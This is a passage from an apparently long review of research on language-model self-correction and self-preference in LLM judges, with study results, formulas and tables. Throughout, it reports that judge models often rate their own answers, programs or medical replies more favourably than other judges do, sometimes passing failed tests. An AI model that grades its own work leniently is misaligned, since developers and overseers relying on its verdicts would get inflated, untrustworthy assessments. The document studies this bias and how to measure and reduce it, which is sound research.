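Here a is the share of first answers that are right, f is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and s is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a is 95%, the model has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so it breaks even only when f is 19 times s. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) similarly concludes, from a mathematical proof and experiments on tiny models, that checking helps as long as the model does not reject too many correct steps.

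Newer models can tell that their own answers are wrong on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a formula comes out true. Solving the puzzle is hard, but checking a solution is easy and requires only the formula. Revision without feedback raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Across five models, it removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

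The same study also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge and reasoning. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% after it revised its answers. The published breakdown implies that it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong ones. The score still rose because most of its initial answers were wrong, so the gain does not show that the model could tell which ones were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 34.2%, changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 16% of its wrong ones, for a gain of about one percentage point.

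### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Another way to test self-correction is to plant an error and see whether the model recovers. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. A different model then inserted an error, for example by moving a decimal point, and the original model continued the altered text as if it had written all of it.

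In one problem, a worker named Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5 times instead. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated overtime pay of $15 an hour, then cited the 1.2 in the problem and corrected the figure to $12.

Recovery depended heavily on the model. On school maths problems, planted errors lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only from 96.4% to 89.3%. The accuracy of two models with 70 billion parameters or slightly more fell from about 96% to between 41% and 44%, and that of the three smallest fell from around 90% to 12% or less. These results show that some models can correct themselves without being asked. However, Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be unusually easy to catch. Eliza's overtime rate, for example, contradicts the question, so the model only has to reread the question to find the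 error.

Models do much worse with their own errors. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer on five maths tests. More than 90% of the later checks confirmed the first answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These percentages make the checks look worse than they were, because a check on a right answer should confirm it. Still, the text after the first answer took up 17 to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

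The contrast is sharpest for DeepSeek-R1, which recovered well from planted errors. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), its checks after answering fixed only five wrong answers, all for formatting. QwQ, another reasoning model, fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Checks may be more useful earlier in the reasoning. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), when models checked an intermediate step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. This would help explain why later checks do poorly, because by the time a reasoning model reaches an answer, it has already caught many of the errors it can catch.

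### Ranking, locating and repairing

When people say a model "knows that it is wrong", they may mean any of three abilities. The model may be able to rank answers by giving right ones higher scores than wrong ones, locate the faulty step or statement in an answer, or repair that fault by replacing it with a correct step or statement. Picking the best of many answers requires only ranking, but targeted revision requires all three.

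A model can correctly rank its answers by how likely they are to be true without being able to find or fix the errors in them. Suppose it writes short biographies of Isaac Newton and an obscure nineteenth-century bridge engineer. It gives the first a P(True) of 0.95 and the second 0.15, and the second does contain a wrong date. The ranking is correct, but the model may have given the low score only because details about obscure people are often wrong. In that case, if a user asks which detail is false, the model has no basis for picking the date over the birthplace. If the user asks for a correction, it may supply another plausible but wrong date.

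Even ranking answers is difficult for models. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models to predict their own behaviour, including how likely they were to answer a given question correctly. They compared these predictions with simple rules, such as always stating the model's average accuracy. Current models did better than the rules across the full set of tasks, but their skill was limited.

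In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could find errors and whether they could correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and asked models to name the first faulty step or say that there was none. In one solution, the fourth step left out the word "hypochlorite", but the final list was complete and in the right order, so a model could be right to approve the answer and still miss the error in the reasoning. GPT-4, the best model at the time, gave the right reply in 52.9% of cases, although people with no special training almost always agreed on where the error was. When Tyen and colleagues told models where the error was, the models fixed many of the wrong answers and spoiled few of the right ones.

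Locating errors remained difficult for later models. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's work even with a correct solution in the prompt. Larger models did better in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), where they wrote their reasoning in separate steps. That paper Judged the models' results against the combined verdict of three other models, which could also be wrong.

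A model's internal activity can reveal an error that the model fails to correct when asked. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a small program used a model's internal activity to flag 200 steps in its solutions as likely errors, and 178 of them were wrong. When prompted to reconsider the flagged steps, the model corrected at most 11.8% of the real errors.

### Slips and gaps

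Whether a second look helps depends on why the model made the error. An error is a slip if the model can recognise it on a second look, and a gap if the model lacks the fact that would expose it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) draw a closely related distinction between questions whose answers a model doesn't know and questions it gets wrong despite knowing the answer. They found that the second kind of error was common across models and datasets.

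The leap-year answer, which gives a cycle of exactly 365.25 days, could reflect a slip or a gap in knowledge. If the model gives the correct figure when asked directly, the error was probably a slip, and a review has a good chance of catching it. If the model repeats 365.25, it probably has a gap, and more reviews are unlikely to help.

*Self-Correction Bench* tries to separate the two experimentally. It places the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. If the model corrects the user's version but leaves its own alone, it evidently had the knowledge it needed. The result is a measure called the blind spot:

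blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error / accuracy after user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's but 20% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot across 14 models without special reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so many of these failures were slips that a small prompt could fix.

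These errors were again planted, and some were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. The study also tested errors that models had made themselves, and the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these when they appeared in the user's message. Missing an error on a second look is evidence of a knowledge gap but not proof, since a model can overlook the same slip twice.

A gap in knowledge does not always produce a high score either. The model in the biography example had little information about the engineer, so its P(True) was low. False or outdated knowledge, like the old treatment guideline in the Swahili example, is more dangerous because the model's confidence can stay high. Asking the model to wait, reason for longer or check again may catch a slip, but it will not reveal that the guideline has changed.

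## How self-preference is measured and how large it is

Apart from any gaps in its knowledge, a judge may show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output more favourably than a stated baseline warrants. Researchers have used several baselines, and their estimates range from no effect to a very large one.

The crudest measure of self-preference is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own answer. It doesn't account for how other judges rank the same answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers to medical questions above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, so the high rate does not by itself show extreme partiality. Qwen 3.8 27B had the weakest answers of the eight models and preferred its own only 18.8% of the time, but it still ranked them a little higher than the other judges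 did.

### Separating preference from quality

Two simple comparisons don't isolate self-preference. A judge may score its own answers above other models' answers because its own are better. It may also score its own answers higher than people do because it is lenient with every model's work.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, combine the two comparisons. People rated 5,364 answers from nine models, and the same nine models then judged them. A regression, which estimates several influences on a score at once, splits each judge's score roughly as follows:

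judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (own answers only) + λ (relatives' answers only)

Here β is how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ is self-preference, and λ is the preference for other models in the judge's family. Suppose leniency is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate the judge's own answer and another model's answer at 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

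GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The effects were often only around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1, so this was enough to affect rankings. The regression relies on human ratings, so if people miss a real difference in quality that the judge's scores reflect, it may count that difference as self-preference.

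Such controls can matter a lot with more recent models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. All ten then rated the 300 selections without being told which model had made each one. The models wrote no prose, so writing style could not reveal the source.

On a seven-point scale, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points below. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. It was 0.18 with those two judges included, but an analysis of all ten judges that let the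 effect differ between them also found no significant effect.

### Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge

Comparing different judges' assessments of the same text also controls for its quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* uses this method with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted through OpenEvidence, a medical information platform.

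Every model then judged all eight answers to every question, shown in random order and without names. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. It then ranked the eight from best to worst on overall clinical judgement, and the ranking did not have to follow the scores.

The main measure is Answer Rank Bias:

Answer Rank Bias = (1 / (J − 1)) × Σ r(outside) − r(own)

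J is the number of judges, r(own) is the rank a model gives its own answer, and the sum covers the ranks the other judges give that answer. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means the model ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did on average. Suppose a model ranks its answer second and the seven other judges rank it 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Their average is 4, so the bias is 4 − 2 = +2 positions.

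Answer Score Bias makes the same comparison with the average score on the five criteria:

Answer Score Bias = s(own) − (1 / (J − 1)) × Σ s(outside)

The third measure is the win rate, which does not remove quality. With Q questions, it is:

Own-Answer Win Rate = rival answers that the judge ranks below its own / (Q × (J − 1))

The table shows all three for the medical questions. The last column follows from the published win rates and rank differences.

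| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate | Average rank from outside judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% | 4.7 |
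| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% | 7.0 |

Judges placed their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did, on a list where an answer can move at most seven positions. The average difference was positive for all eight judges, and chance is unlikely to explain it for any of them.

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of rival answers. The likely explanation is that Terra is a strict marker. The published averages imply that it gave its own answers about 3.7 out of 5, while the outside judges gave them about 4.4. If, for example, Terra gave a rival answer 3.3 and the outside judges gave it 4.5, Terra would be harsh on both answers but harsher on the rival's. Answer Score Bias would reflect only the low score for its own answer. Ranks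 avoid this problem because every judge has the same eight places to assign.

One problem with ranks is that they limit how much bias a judge can show. The outside judges placed Opus's answers at 2.0 on average, so its Answer Rank Bias could be at most about 1.0, and it was 0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B could have reached 6.0 but had 0.32. Answer Rank Bias is therefore a poor guide to which judge is the most partial.

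The outside judges are biased too. Terra's win rate implies that it ranked its own answer above Opus's on more than half of the questions. If Opus's answers were in fact the best, an impartial Opus would still appear to favor itself, because judges such as Terra had ranked its answers too low.

### What changed the result and what did not

The bias might arise because judges reward answers written in a style that suits the five criteria. To test this, the researchers had the judges rank the answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria. The average bias in this test was 1.26 positions, and only Qwen 3.8 27B's bias, +0.16, could plausibly have been zero.

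When the researchers labelled every answer to 200 questions with the name of the model that wrote it, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Hiding names therefore gives little protection against self-preference. Chae and colleagues found that judges rated a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt described it as "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, regardless of which model had made it. An important difference between the experiments is that a real model name can carry a reputation that the words "your own" do not.

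Medical specialty made little difference. The average bias ranged from 0.91 positions in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a spread that could be due to chance.

The eight models also played the physician in 200 simulated consultations, with Mistral Small 3.1 as the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, smaller than for the single questions, and did not clearly depend on conversation length.

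A win rate can mislead as a measure of self-preference because it also depends on the quality of the model's output. The eight judges together ranked Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations first after two turns and last after eight. The model's win rate in its own rankings fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its Answer Rank Bias stayed positive throughout, between 0.38 and 0.62.

Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers when the paper appeared, so the study can show that the judges disagreed but not which of them were wrong. A judge that ranks its own answer two places higher than the others do may be overrating it, or the others may be underrating it. Each model answered each question only once, and each judging condition ran only once, so the study cannot show how much the results would vary between runs.

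### Counting failed criteria that a judge passes

Measuring error requires tasks where the right verdict is known. Pombal and colleagues used two benchmarks where software can check every criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. They used 177 of these, with 5,685 tests in total. The judge reads a program and decides whether it would pass a given test.

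Twelve models from five families wrote the answers and also judged them. Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that an answer really failed, and calculated how often the judge marked them as passed:

wrong-pass rate = failed criteria marked as passed / all failed criteria

They then compared the judge's rate for its own work with its rate for unrelated models:

ratio = wrong-pass rate for own answers / average wrong-pass rate for unrelated models' answers

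Suppose a judge's own answers fail 100 criteria, and the judge wrongly marks 30 of them as met. Unrelated models' answers also fail 100 criteria, and the judge wrongly marks 20 as met. The ratio is 30% / 20% = 1.5, so the judge is 50% more likely to overlook a failure when the answer is its own. A judge that overlooks 60% of everyone's failures has a ratio of 1, because it is equally lenient with all answers. The ratio counts only real failures, so it measures harmful self-preference and does not rise when a judge correctly approves its own good work.

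HealthBench, the test of medical chat assistants, has no such known verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges, one from each family, as the standard. These ratios therefore also measure disagreement with that panel. In the table, "clearly" means that the 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Benchmark | Lowest ratio | Median | Highest ratio | Judges clearly above 1 | Judges clearly below 1 |
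|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.47 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.83 | 1.44 | 20.15 | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| HealthBench | 0.71 | 1.02 | 1.54 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Self-preference is common but not universal. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 17.0% of the criteria that its own output failed and 24.1% of those that unrelated models' output failed, a ratio of 0.71. Some of the high ratios are uncertain. GPT-5 has the highest ratio on IFEval, but it is based on only 7 wrong passes among 32 failures, and its interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

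The HealthBench ratios may be too low for some judges because the standard included a vote from each judge's own model family. When Pombal and colleagues removed that vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

They also calculated the effect on final HealthBench scores. These scores are out of 100, and a few points can decide the order of leading models. After subtracting each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overscored itself by 4.6 points relative to the panel and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, while Llama 4 Maverick's figure was close to zero.

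### Why a ratio of 20 can coexist with 97% accuracy

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and it wrongly judged 128 of these (38.0%) as passes. Its average wrong-pass rate for unrelated models was 1.9%, which gives a ratio of about 20. Those 128 errors barely affect its overall accuracy, because it gave roughly 68,000 verdicts in all, and 97% of them were right.

The small denominator also exaggerates the contrast with other judges. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 77.8% of its own failed tests and 57.9% of unrelated models' failed tests. Its ratio is 1.34, but the gap is 20 percentage points, compared with 36 for GPT-5. A developer who wants to know how many bad programs will get through needs both rates as well as the ratio.

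Strong models may also make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs that the twelve judges often marked wrongly, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped programs by how accurately the judges had marked them and recalculated the ratios within four of the groups. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of these, so difficulty seems to account for part of the effect but not all of it. In the easiest of the four, GPT-5 caught all of its roughly 70 failures.

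Controlling for difficulty weakens the evidence of self-preference more for gpt-oss-120B. Its overall ratio was 5.97, but in the two hardest of the four groups it was 1.1 and 2.0, and neither was clearly above 1. Grouping by difficulty is an approximate control, because two programs that are equally hard to judge on average can contain different bugs, and a model may be especially likely to miss the kind of bug it makes itself.

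### Comparisons, single scores and rubrics

The judging format affects the size of the bias. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues had nine judges apply the same criteria using comparisons, single scores and rubrics.

Self-preference was much stronger in comparisons than in the other two forms. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge may identify and favour its own text more easily when another model's text is next to it. Rubrics had no consistent advantage over single scores, and judging one criterion at a time produced slightly more bias than judging them all at once. The ranking of eight medical answers is also a comparison, so its results may not carry over to a template that scores one answer at a time.

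Raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort from the default to high increased its accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. The intervals around the two ratios overlap, so the increase in self-preference may be partly chance.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Using another model from the same company as the judge removes only part of the self-preference problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. The paper notes that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it does not isolate the preference for the other model in the family. But if judges had favored only their own answers, the average would have been about half as large. If the average gives all the rankings equal weight, the published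 figures imply that a model favors its own answer by about 1.4 positions and the answer of the other model in its family by about 1.2.

Pombal and colleagues excluded a model's own work from their family ratio. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly marked gpt-oss-120B's failed tests as passed 11.9 times as often as those of unrelated models. gpt-oss-120B had a ratio of 8.95 for GPT-5's programs and 5.97 for its own. The two Claude models had family ratios of 1.6 and 1.7, while Gemma 3 12B's was slightly below 1. Spiliopoulou and colleagues similarly found family preference among GPT and Claude judges but not among Llama and Mistral judges.

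Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied family preference with four older model families and 194 prompts. Judges compared answers from different families in both orders, and no judge assessed its own output. Family preference is usually calculated as a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others. On this measure, Qwen's preference for its family was 16.0 percentage points and Yi's was −0.4. But the measure almost entirely reflected answer quality, with which it had a correlation of 0.95.

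Awuni and colleagues then compared different judges on answers from the same model family. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so the gap was 7.6 points for both families. The earlier comparison had exaggerated Qwen's preference because its answers were strong, and had hidden Yi's because its answers were weak. Across the four families, the preference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and adjusting for human judgements of the answers did not reduce it.

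### Studies that find little or nothing

Some studies with similar controls find no clear self-preference. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. After he accounted for how appealing each model's text was to all the judges, and how much each judge liked model-written text in general, models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points (interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the true effect could be zero.

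The five judges did share a strong preference for text written by models. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones in 77–95% of cases, while people chose them 36% of the time. A judge with this preference would overrate its own text against a human's, but it would also overrate GPT-4's. Żatuchin notes that the result bears on the business of his company, which measures how AI systems describe brands, though his figures come from public data.

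*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports no self-preference for gpt-oss-120B, whose verdicts on its own summaries were within 1.5 points of three other judges' verdicts. The same model had a ratio of 5.97 on code and 1.00 on HealthBench, so a result on one task does little to predict the result on another. The summary study tested only one model judging its own output and could have missed a small effect.

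The choice of baseline can also shrink the measured effect. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's verdicts with those of three outside models, so any error those models share becomes part of the standard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for other models' wrong answers. With this baseline, only about half of the earlier findings it re-examined remained statistically significant.

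### How far a panel of judges helps

A common remedy is to replace the single judge with a panel. Pombal and colleagues took the largest judge from each of the five families and used their majority verdict on each criterion. The table compares each member's ratio for its own programs on LiveCodeBench with the panel's ratio for the same programs.

| Model | Ratio when it judges itself | Ratio when the panel judges it |
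|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel reduced the ratio for four of the five models, and the small increase for Qwen could be due to chance. On IFEval, where the ratios started lower, none of the changes was statistically significant. A ratio well below 1 is not a sign of fairness either. The panel overlooked Gemma's failures less than half as often as those of unrelated models, perhaps because Gemma's bugs were easier to see.

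Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel with one in which a judge came from the same model family as one of the two candidates. The two panels produced different winners in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of that difference probably comes from ordinary disagreement between judges, since the judges often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places.

Even with judges from five model families, the panel on LiveCodeBench wrongly passed GPT-5's failed tests about four times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so each wrong pass also required votes from at least two judges from other companies, and self-preference cannot explain their votes.

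## Whether the cause is authorship, familiarity or ignorance

Suppose a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then grades that answer as correct. The cause may be authorship, if something in the prompt or the text marks the answer as the model's own. It may be familiarity, if the model gives higher scores to any text that resembles what it would write. Or it may be ignorance, if the model lacks the knowledge to detect the error, in which case it would approve the same answer from any source.

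Each explanation predicts something different when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Another model gives the same wrong answer | Only the author label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Lower score | Score changes |
| Familiarity | Lower score only if the wording is less familiar | No change |
| Ignorance | Same score | No change |

The causes can also combine. A model's answers reflect what it learned in training, so the text most familiar to it may also contain the errors it is least able to detect.

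### Deserved and harmful self-preference

When a question has a checkable answer, researchers can test whether a judge is right to prefer its own work. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, and programming tasks. Each model then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, seeing every pair in both orders.

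The useful cases are those in which exactly one of the two answers is right. If the judge votes for its own right answer, the preference is deserved. If it votes for its own wrong answer over a right one, the preference is harmful. This gives two measures:

deserved share = votes for own right answers / all votes for own answers

harmful rate = votes for own wrong answers / cases where only the other answer was right

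Strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. On the maths problems, 97.3% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answers were justified, as were 96.6% of Llama 3.3 70B's. Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tests.

The deserved share depends heavily on the opponent, though. A strong model that always voted for itself would have a high deserved share against weak opponents, because its answer would usually be right. On the knowledge test, 92.7% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were deserved when it faced the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, but only 45.0% when it faced GPT-4o.

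The harmful rate tended to rise with ability. On the maths problems it was 57.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, and on the knowledge test it was 53.7% and 73.5%. The larger model made fewer errors but judged in their favour more often. The pattern was weaker for programming and did not always hold. On maths, Llama 3.3 70B had a harmful rate of 34.3%, close to the 32.7% of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

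Strong models also make few errors to study. The 86.2% is an equally weighted average over seven opponents. The rate was exactly 100% for five of them, which suggests very small samples, and 53.3% against GPT-4o.

Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as overconfidence. It could equally come from the choice of questions, since the questions a strong model gets wrong are likely to be the hardest to judge. A model that gets a hard problem wrong may well reach the same wrong answer when it acts as judge, and would then vote for that answer whoever had written it.

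### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg and colleagues start from a simple definition of bias, the share of votes a judge gives its own answers minus the share those answers deserve. They then split it into two parts:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × own-vote rate when wrong − accuracy × (1 − own-vote rate when right)

Accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one. The first part of the formula covers the votes a judge gives its own answers when they are worse, and the second covers the votes it does not give them when they are better.

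Take a judge with an accuracy of 0.7 that votes for itself 40% of the time when its answer is worse and 90% of the time when its answer is better:

unearned credit = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

unrecognised merit = 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

bias = 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05

The judge votes for its own answer 75% of the time, although its answer is better only 70% of the time. This difference can hide errors, because votes for its worse answers can be offset by votes against its better ones. If the judge voted for its better answers only 83% of the time, the bias would be almost zero, even though it would still vote for 40% of its worse answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on the votes for worse answers.

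### Another model's wrong answer as a control

A judge that votes for its own worse answers 40% of the time is not necessarily doing so because it wrote them. To test whether authorship matters, Roytburg and colleagues keep the question and the better answer the same, but replace the judge's worse answer with one from another model that also lost to the better answer. Neither answer is then the judge's own.

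If the other model's answer gets 36% of the votes, only the remaining 4 percentage points of the original 40% can be due to authorship. In the example above, this reduces the unearned credit attributable to authorship from 0.12 to 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012.

They applied this control to four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared.

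That number looks more dramatic than it is for two reasons. The starting figure counts every vote a judge casts for its own worse answer as self-preference, so a judge that chose at random would start at 50% and end at zero, a reduction of 100%. The average also appears to be a plain mean over 50 combinations of model and task. Some of these reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred the other model's worse answer to its own, and counting each of those as 100% would lower the average to about 85%. Either way, the earlier experiments mostly measured difficulty in judging.

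The remainder was very uneven, as these examples show.

| Judge | Task | Votes for own worse answer | Excess over the control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General requests | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Knowledge | 18.7% | −12.6 |
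| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Self-preference persisted most consistently in the larger Qwen2.5 models. On the knowledge test, it remained statistically significant for seven of the 11 judges. On maths, it clearly persisted for only two, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, whose results are based on 24 and 20 wrong answers.

The negative result for GPT-4 may reflect the quality of the control summaries, which came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. These summaries had lost to the same competing summaries as GPT-4's, but they could still have been better than GPT-4's, in which case GPT-4 was right to give them more votes.

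The same problem affects factual questions, because two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways. A judge that wrongly identifies Sydney as Australia's capital will favour "Sydney" over "Melbourne" even if authorship has no effect on its scores. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran a stricter check on the maths, knowledge and programming tests, using only control answers with the same error as the judge's. Three of the 11 judges still favoured their own version: Llama 3.3 70B by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8. The other eight did not. Failure to spot the error cannot fully explain the three positive results, because both answers contained it. Those judges may have recognised their own reasoning, found its wording more familiar or judged it better argued.

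The judges' uncertainty also depended more on the question than on the author. When a judge's vote was close to evenly split on its own worse answer, it usually was on the other model's too (a correlation of 0.85). This fits the ignorance explanation, but it is weak evidence for or against small preferences, which could shift the votes without making them much more or less certain.

All the judges in this study are now old. Most belong to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and the newest, Llama 4 Scout, dates from 2025, so the 89.6% should not be read as an estimate for current models.

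### When two programs fail the same test

Pombal and colleagues made a similar comparison with a stronger judge and got a different result. They took programming tests that GPT-5's program and one other model's program both failed, and compared how often GPT-5 wrongly marked each program as passing. They did the same for medical answers, using criteria that a panel of judges had decided both answers failed.

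| GPT-5 compared with | Programming: ratio of wrong passes (95% interval) | Medical answers: ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.1 (3.9–23.5) | 1.30 (1.18–1.46) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 (3.1–12.8) | 1.46 (1.32–1.62) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 12.3 (6.5–39.0) | 1.44 (1.30–1.59) |

The programming ratios are imprecise because each is based on only 209 to 247 tests, but even the lowest interval starts at about three. So GPT-5 was several times more likely to overlook a failure in its own program than a failure of the same test in another model's program, a difference that general difficulty with the test cannot explain.

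A more specific kind of ignorance could still explain the result, because the two programs may contain different bugs and GPT-5 may overlook the kind it makes itself. Separating this from authorship would require comparing programs with the same bug, as in the same-error check above.

Some of Pombal and colleagues' other results also point to difficulty in checking as a cause. When they grouped programs by length, the average self-preference ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter and 5.32 for the longest, which are probably harder to check. The medical answers showed a much weaker trend, from 0.96 to 1.10, and answers to simple formatting instructions showed none. Dropping the formatting criteria on which judges disagreed most also reduced self-preference, but a developer then gets no verdict on the hardest criteria.

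Judges from different companies share some of this difficulty. When every model's program fails a test, every "pass" verdict is an error, so any agreement beyond chance must come from errors the judges share. On such tests, agreement among five judges from five model families was 0.15 for programming and 0.31 for formatting instructions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

### Recognition and familiarity

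Two papers from 2024 give the main rival explanations for why models favour their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng) found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri) attributed the preference to familiarity, measured by perplexity. Perplexity is low when a model gives a high probability to each word in a text, so a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should favour another model's text just as much when its perplexity is equally low.

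Pombal and colleagues tested both ideas on nine open-weight judges. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each output. They then split the judge's own outputs by whether it said it had written them, and calculated self-preference for each group.

| Task | Ratio when the judge claimed its output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 |
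| Programming | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical answers | 1.01 | 0.78 |

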